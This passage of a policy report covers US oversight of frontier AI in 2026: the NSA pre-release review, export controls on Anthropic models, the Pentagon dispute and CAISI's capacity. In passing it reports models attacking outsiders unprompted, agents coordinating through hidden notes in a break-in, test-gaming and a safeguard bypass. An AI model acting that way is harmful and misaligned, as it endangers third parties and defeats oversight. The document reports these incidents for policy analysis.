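| Who examines it | Unspecified "Federal Government" | The same | Officials from various parts of the administration |
| Use by the company's own staff | No limit | No limit | Some limits during the review |

Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A developer may therefore have to ask whether its next model qualifies, even after reading the framework.

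The word "closed" excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* describes the same limit, citing people familiar with the meeting. TechCentral.ie suggests the aim was to help American companies compete with China, whose leading developers release open models. A company can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so checking it before release would be more valuable than checking a closed one. The exclusion also covers the Chinese systems that most worry the administration, although DeepSeek and Moonshot were unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA.

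Some makers of open models told Nolan that they don't welcome their exemption. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved", and they aren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Smaller developers also object that a few dominant firms are shaping the rules in private. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that companies that never received a briefing may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. The Daily Signal later reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

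Opponents of the secrecy have tried to force the government to publish the framework. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request and argued that the agencies involved could not claim executive privilege, which protects some presidential communications. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 September that agencies had been sued over the undisclosed rules. The framework was still unpublished a week later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

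### How officials have used the review

Officials reviewed models before they had a framework. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* describes how OpenAI, at the White House's request, limited GPT-5.6 to a handful of approved American organisations in June. OpenAI released the model widely in July, and that month Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity model. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, people expected the framework to mirror these reviews.

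There is little evidence of what has happened since August. Late that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and wrote that it was working with the government to expand access. The same month, a senior official said the government's policy of reviewing models before release applied to "every new frontier model". These statements suggest that the leading developers were cooperating by autumn, but they don't show how long any review took or whether officials asked for changes.

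Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its own tests while the administration put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Those reports might have filled some of the gap.

It is also unclear how freely companies can choose their trusted partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that companies will need explicit government approval for their lists of partners. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Both could be true if a company can legally ignore the government's objection but is afraid to. In June the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, so a developer has reason to think that refusing could harm its business.

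### Who tests first, Washington or London

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the request as the institute's second setback in a month.

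The administration gave two reasons for the request: it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and, in the official's words, "they're American companies". The request is consistent with the order, which puts government access before release to "other trusted partners". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* noted in August that it is unclear whether a foreign government can be such a partner. According to PPC Land, some critics of the May draft had worried that a 90-day window would stop companies from sharing models with allied countries' testers.

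The security argument has some merit, because two months earlier a model that UK AISI was testing had attacked a real software project over an open internet connection. But the institute has since tightened its rules, and that kind of risk is a reason to agree on safe testing conditions with Britain rather than make it wait. Nationality is an even weaker reason for delay, since people everywhere use these models.

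The two governments look for different things, so a delay matters more than it may seem to. The US order covers hacking ability, while UK AISI also tests for unprompted attacks and weak safeguards against biological misuse. If the US takes its full 30 days first, a company in a hurry can save time by skipping the British tests, which no law requires.

The White House seems to have reversed the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that it had done so and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that neither the administration nor the two companies had immediately responded to questions. UK AISI published results for both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in October, so it did test them, though perhaps too late to influence their release. The request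 also fits a wider pattern, since Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) had described the administration in July as blocking allies from the most powerful models. Nothing in the order would prevent a similar request in future.

### Is hacking ability the right thing to measure?

The only danger the order covers is hacking. A model could give expert help with a biological weapon, or deceive the people who supervise it, and still fall below the threshold. The models that are best at hacking tend to be the most capable in other ways, so the threshold may well cover most of the models that matter. But even after a model is designated, reviewers whose task is to measure how well it hacks may not look for other dangers during the 30 days.

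Even within cybersecurity, the benchmark measures only part of the danger. It is meant to show what a model can do when told to attack, but in the summer's incidents, models attacked outsiders without being told to. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 might both score highly, and officials still could not tell from the scores which is more likely to attack outsiders without instruction.

The administration could reasonably answer that it started with the danger it understood best. Hacking is fairly easy to measure, the government has expertise in it, and defenders can act on the results by patching their software. CAISI's separate agreements also allow for tests of other risks. This reasoning supports the order as a first step but gives little reason to rely on it alone.

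### Models that never leave the company

The 30 days are counted back from a release, so a model that a developer only uses internally never triggers the review. The summer's most serious incident, the Hugging Face break-in, involved such a model. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in to early May, when agents working with an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to catch this.

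The reported limits on staff access complicate this criticism. During the review, a company is supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and restrict its own employees' access. If companies comply, the framework restrains internal use for up to a month. But the models they have to submit are nearly ready for launch, and by then their staff may have been using them for months.

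Officials could fix this without asking Trump to change the order. It already lets developers ask about models "under development", so the framework could invite them to ask when they start using a model internally. The NSA could then at least learn that a powerful model exists.

### The NSA as judge of its own standard

The NSA director makes the final decision on the threshold and, on the usual reading, on which models exceed it. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models will escape review, and if it is too low, harmless ones will be delayed. Nobody outside a small group of officials can notice either mistake.

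The agency also may not judge models impartially if it hopes to use them. It breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, so a model that hacks well is useful to it. In a memorandum of 5 June, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

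Juan Londono of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could allow the government to "weaponize" the policy against a company it was fighting with. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. Londono still considered the order a step in the right direction. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the job instead, so that people can see and question its decisions.

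Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the review with how the government approves drugs, checks vehicle safety and grants environmental permits. Each involves some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. The comparison of process is fair, but those regulators also have legal power to say no. A body that can only advise arguably needs fewer safeguards, if developers really are free to ignore its advice.

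### What secrecy protects

Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, or to score just below the threshold, and officials would learn little about the model's real ability. The questions might also draw on secret hacking methods that the NSA would not want criminals to learn.

The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret don't apply to the review procedure, because nobody could cheat on a test by knowing how long the review lasts, which officials see the model or how they choose partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, also criticised keeping the framework hidden. I find no convincing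 answer to this objection in officials' statements to reporters.

 Officials' main reply, that the document is still changing, would justify publishing it with a date on it.

A 30-day review is easier to justify than a longer one, which would probably have discouraged some companies from taking part. A month lets defenders start addressing the worst flaws before release, but a company that submits a nearly finished model has little time to fix anything serious.

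### A proposal for independent assessors

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, proposed two changes that would keep the order's basic design. The first would separate the body that sets the standard from the one that checks models against it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term contracts. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud computing services after an outside assessment.

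The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and many already work with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. This avoids the conflict of interest when a company picks its own auditor. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be good at catching technical mistakes, but less likely to resist if officials wanted to punish a particular company. Adding an assessor would also take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

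Under the second change, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified for early access, and a software firm could see why a competitor had received access first. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that the choice of partners could create a tiered market in which favoured companies get the best models early.

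Publishing these criteria looks like the better of the two changes because it would cost little, take no time from the review and reveal nothing about the classified tests. Neither change would extend the review to biological weapons or to models that a company does not release.

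## Export controls and government purchasing as pressure

Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for two models it had just released. The department relied on export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had used its position as a customer to pressure Anthropic, first by demanding new contract terms and then by excluding it as a supplier. Congress designed neither power for overseeing AI developers, but both affected Anthropic sooner and more severely than any pledge, test or investigation had.

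### How one letter creates a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting items that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter can usually check its product and destination against published lists to see whether it needs a licence. Part 744 of the regulations adds controls that depend on who will use an item and for what. Under these controls, BIS can require a licence for an unlisted item if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a user such as a foreign military intelligence service.

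BIS can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it a private notice, called an is-informed letter, which takes effect at once and without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. Those letters concerned particular buyers, so the companies that received them could still sell to everyone else.

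Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled design to a colleague from India who has no green card, for example, that counts as an export to India.

### The June 2026 order, day by day

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw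 risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon had raised its concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable or Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at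 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived.

On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On Monday 15 June Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. The meeting ended without a deal, according to a Wired report relayed in The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

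Others began to challenge the order while the talks continued. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled.

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. A second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but kept the controls on Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because the government could approve its users by name.

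On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports, from a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fable returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

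Anthropic published a longer list of promises. It said it would give government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and computing power, quickly tell officials about serious bypasses of those safeguards, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this continued earlier work, so outsiders can't tell how much the order added. No penalty for breaking these promises has been made public, but BIS could send another letter.

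### Two accounts of the bypass

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and the government's, which comes mostly from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that the result was serious enough to make a "cyber weapon" work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

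Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government and that the method had uncovered a few minor, previously known flaws. After two weeks of testing, it added that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

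Anthropic's account is more specific, and other researchers could check it by running the same requests on the same models, but it comes from the company with the most to lose. Officials have published no comparable evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and, when asked who had done the analysis, pointed to CAISI (S&P Global (2026)). Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view accurately, the government's own testers were less alarmed than the order implies.

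The two sides also seem to disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. Sacks described a request and a refusal, while the person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration first contacted the company on the Friday. Both accounts can be true if officials made the request, were refused and sent the letter all in one day, which would have left very little time to examine a technical report.

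Officials still had decent reasons for what they did that Friday. The warning came from a company that knew Anthropic's models well, and only the safeguards kept the public from using what Anthropic itself called the best tool for finding and exploiting software flaws. Nobody could rule out within a few hours that a small bypass was part of a larger one. These reasons support a pause of some days while experts look at the evidence, but they get weaker as the days pass, and they don't justify withholding an explanation afterwards.

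The order led to a technical fix within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic is right about the other models, an attacker could have used one of them throughout, so it is doubtful that the fix made anyone safer.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The other was the rule in Part 744 on military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

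Both grounds assume that a foreigner who uses a model is receiving an export. When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable, the model runs on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud providers, and the user receives only the answer, not the model's weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treating remote use of software as outside its controls, and that they are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives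 passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

The government can respond that a model's answers can transfer its abilities. Foreign developers have copied abilities from American models by sending them huge numbers of questions and training on the replies, a method known as distillation. Anthropic has itself complained about this, which makes it harder for the company to argue that answers give nothing away. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an individual answer might be controlled "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory fits the text of the regulations better, but Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

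The department's position is strongest for employees. A foreign engineer who handles the weights has access to the technology itself, so requiring a licence is fairly conventional. The requirement could also apply to a model that the company has never released, which few other instruments cover. Rozenshtein points out that it might also exclude some of the people best able to fix the model. The department's reading looks weak for ordinary customers, whose cut-off forced the global shutdown.

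No court has settled the question, but an order can achieve its purpose even when its legal basis is doubtful. Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a long fight with its newest models switched off would have been expensive even if it won. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the general statute under which companies challenge federal agencies. This leaves a plaintiff with narrower arguments, such as that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution.

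### What the government can demand as a customer

A government that buys AI can, like any large customer, write terms into the contract, decide who is eligible to sell to it, and exclude a supplier. Checking eligibility can itself give officials a close look at a company. Anthropic got a top-secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting, and its Claude models had to pass federal cloud security checks before agencies could use them for sensitive work. Officials could also use such conditions to favour safer developers, for example by buying only models that an independent body has tested.

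In 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove a developer's safety limits. The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes them as largely undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The ban was purely contractual, because the company could neither see how the military used Claude nor stop it.

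In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing laws were written without anticipating the surveillance AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

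Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

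Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

Most of the leverage came from the effect of that last step on Anthropic's other customers. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so losing it alone would have put limited pressure on a company of Anthropic's size. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because so many of its customers also sell to the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm.

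### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to bring two cases, as its appeal brief explains (Anthropic, 2026). The cases had opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | Military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
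| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures challenged | The ban across agencies and the ban on dealings with contractors | None |
| Early ruling | 26 March 2026: judge blocks the measures | 8 April 2026: court declines to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
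| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Pentagon officials had first suggested that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but later argued only that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin also pointed to an email that a senior Pentagon official sent Amodei a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, saying "I think we are very close here". Agencies kept working with Anthropic on its Mythos model that spring, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

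Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, and she did not order anyone to buy Claude. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch. Lin objected to the measures that went beyond choosing a supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

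The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to pause the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military supply during a war (quoted in MeriTalk). In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the military considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

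Katsas's worry is a fair reason not to buy a product. A commander doesn't want a system that might refuse in the middle of a mission, and a developer with strong views could train its next model to do that. But the worry is a weaker reason to apply a sabotage law to a company that announced its limits openly and wrote them into its contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade group, fears in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that other contractors now can't tell what might count as a supply chain risk.

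The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. Anthropic still sells to civilian agencies and added a newer model to its government service in September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. In late November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

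### When pressure becomes coercion

US officials may criticise a company, ask it to change, warn it about the law and try to persuade it to drop a client whose views they dislike, but they may not use their power over the company to punish or suppress those views. The Supreme Court explained this limit in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that she offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment.

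In *Vullo*, the Court considered the official's wording and tone, her authority over the company, whether the company understood her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. Hegseth's ultimatum would count as a threat on all four counts. That alone does not make it illegal, since customers often threaten to take their business elsewhere. Lin relied on *Vullo* for a narrower point, that the government can't avoid the First Amendment by targeting a company's business relationships instead of targeting its speech directly.

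*Vullo* would help a developer much less against an order like the one in June. Officials who say "fix this or we will restrict it" about a faulty safeguard are not suppressing a viewpoint, so the developer would have to show that safety was a pretext. Some evidence suggests it was. Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But Lutnick and Bessent, rather than Hegseth, led the government's response, and they settled the matter quickly. Officials also got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, although by request rather than by order.

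### Tim Wu's case for threats

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, defended this kind of pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). Agencies often steer an industry through warning letters, speeches and private meetings instead of formal rules, and many legal scholars regard this as a way of evading proper procedure. Wu argued that such threats make sense when a technology is new and the facts are changing, because they are quick to make and easy to drop, while a formal rule may lock in a mistake that takes years to undo. He thought they were much harder to justify in a mature industry.

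Frontier AI closely fits Wu's description of a suitable industry. His argument also explains better than the export statutes why a case like the one in June is useful. Officials saw a problem, applied pressure, got a fix and eased off in less time than BIS would need to draft a rule.

Jerry Brito, another legal scholar, replied to Wu in 2014 that threats let agencies avoid the courts and the public, and that companies give in even when the agency has no authority to carry out the threat. His objection is strong here because the authority to control remote access is doubtful, and the only lawsuit that might have tested that authority ended when the pressure ended.

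Wu's approach also works only if companies know what they should do differently. Kessler made a clear public threat in July when he told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model, and that developers who ignore the review process in Trump's June order now know this. The threat gives the supposedly voluntary review some force, much as the prospect of a mandate does in bargaining over pledges. But Anthropic had already tested Fable with the government before its release and, by one account, received approval. A rival might reasonably conclude that cooperating early offers little protection.

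### What the June order lacked

Using export controls, the government made Anthropic take two models offline within hours, which no other instrument had achieved. The government had published no criteria for when a model becomes too dangerous to export, held no hearing and set no test for lifting the controls. Kessler confirmed that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy did not formally review the letter, as they would a licence application. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), members of Congress asked what would persuade the department to restore access, how long the decision would take and who would make it, all of which a company in Anthropic's position would need to know on the first day.

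The export control was also badly matched to the risk, because it restricts foreigners, and a criminal in the United States could misuse Fable as easily as one abroad. It affected American users only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. A company that checked its customers' passports could have complied while keeping the model available to every American with the same weakness unfixed.

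Both leading developers disliked the approach. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet those criteria. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted a defined procedure instead of case-by-case decisions. Regulated companies generally prefer predictable rules, so their agreement does not prove the order was wrong. But predictability also matters for safety, because a developer can only build safeguards to meet a standard it has seen.

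The Commerce Department could supply part of this without a new law. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security identify the technical features of models that cause concern and publish a control on them in a temporary category of its export list. Every developer could then check its own models against the control, and the department would have to explain why one model needs a licence when a similar one does not. Publishing the control would also give opponents a specific rule to challenge in court, which may be one reason to expect more private letters.

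## Staff, money and independence of the overseeing bodies

A government needs people who can judge the evidence, whether it is investigating AI developers, testing their models or threatening action. In 2026 the US government had few such people and kept changing who led them. The head of the export bureau credited CAISI with the analysis behind the June export order, but CAISI has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

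### What fails when a part is missing

Supervisory capacity is what an overseeing body needs to do its job: expert staff, a budget, computing power, secure facilities, legal access to companies, and enough independence to report unwelcome results. A body that lacks one of these can rarely make up for it by having more of another.

Officials without expert staff can run a standard set of questions on a model, but they can't tell whether a low score means the model is safe or the test was badly built, so they end up asking the developer. CISA, one of the three bodies that designed the classified tests for the 30-day review, may end up without the experts it needs to interpret results. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

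Money and computing power limit how much testing a body can do. Even testing models that others have trained costs millions of dollars a year in computing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. A body that can afford only a few runs of a long hacking task learns little if those runs reveal no dangerous ability.

Secure facilities let officials use secret knowledge in their tests and give a developer some assurance that nobody will steal its model, but they are scarce. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer, quoted by the America First Policy Institute, knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with that much capacity on classified networks. Commercial data centres that year had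 tens or hundreds of thousands of the same chips.

Even a well-equipped overseeing body sees only what companies agree to show it if it has no legal right of access. A body that lacks independence may find a serious fault and be unable to tell anyone outside the government.

### CAISI, the UK AISI and the EU AI Office

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20–30 full-time | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff |
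| Yearly budget | About $11 million, plus about $5 million from a one-off award | £66 million (about $88 million) | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access, and impose fines through the Commission |
| Reports to | Commerce Department, through NIST, and informally to a White House office | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
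| Can it publish? | Officials have paused its reports on models | Yes, and it often does | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets |

The British figures are the institute's own, and the European headcount is from the Commission in 2025. Only some of the AI Office's staff supervise general-purpose models, so its staffing advantage over the other bodies is smaller than it looks in the table. NIST doesn't give a separate headcount for CAISI in its main budget table, but its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work.

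Published figures for CAISI's budget differ too. In a letter asking for more money, Members of the U.S. House (2026) put it at $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work, while Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give $11 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million, including half of a $10 million award from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. GSA announced that award in 2024, in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, so CAISI can't count on it in future.

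An Associated Press story published by ABC News says CAISI gets about one-eighth of its British counterpart's funding, while Transformer says the British institute gets almost six times as much as CAISI. The two ratios agree once the one-off award is taken into account, since both then imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

The companies have far more money. Alphabet, Google's parent, has a yearly turnover of more than €300 billion, so it takes in the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget in less than twenty minutes. Most of that money comes from advertising, but the gap is also large for AI alone. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a pay package worth as much as $1.5 billion, which is more than CAISI would spend in a century at its current budget, although Meta disputed that description of the offer.

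Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a tester doesn't need to match a developer's spending. It is therefore more useful to compare CAISI's spending with UK AISI's than with Alphabet's, and UK AISI's spending seems to produce results. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, and it did find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent a year earlier. But its team of 20 to 30 people can't give every major model the attention it gave ChatGPT Agent.

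### The pay gap and the revolving door

The ordinary US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, and bonuses could not normally take an employee past $250,600. Median software engineers at AI companies earn more than $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that new PhDs there often get twice the pay-scale cap, and that senior researchers get at least five times the cap. A senior researcher who moves to CAISI might give up around $800,000 a year.

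New officials may also have to sell shares in technology companies, because federal conflict-of-interest rules restrict their work on matters that affect their investments. For someone who joined a developer early, this can be a bigger sacrifice than the lower salary.

The overseeing bodies still attract some people who have worked at AI companies. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, became CAISI's head of AI safety. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, also worked at OpenAI and now advises the British prime minister on AI. UK AISI has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, well below what the companies pay, so such researchers presumably value the work, the access to unreleased models and the chance to influence policy. The Federation of American Scientists thinks freedom to publish would attract others. If so, pausing CAISI's reports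 makes it harder for CAISI to recruit.

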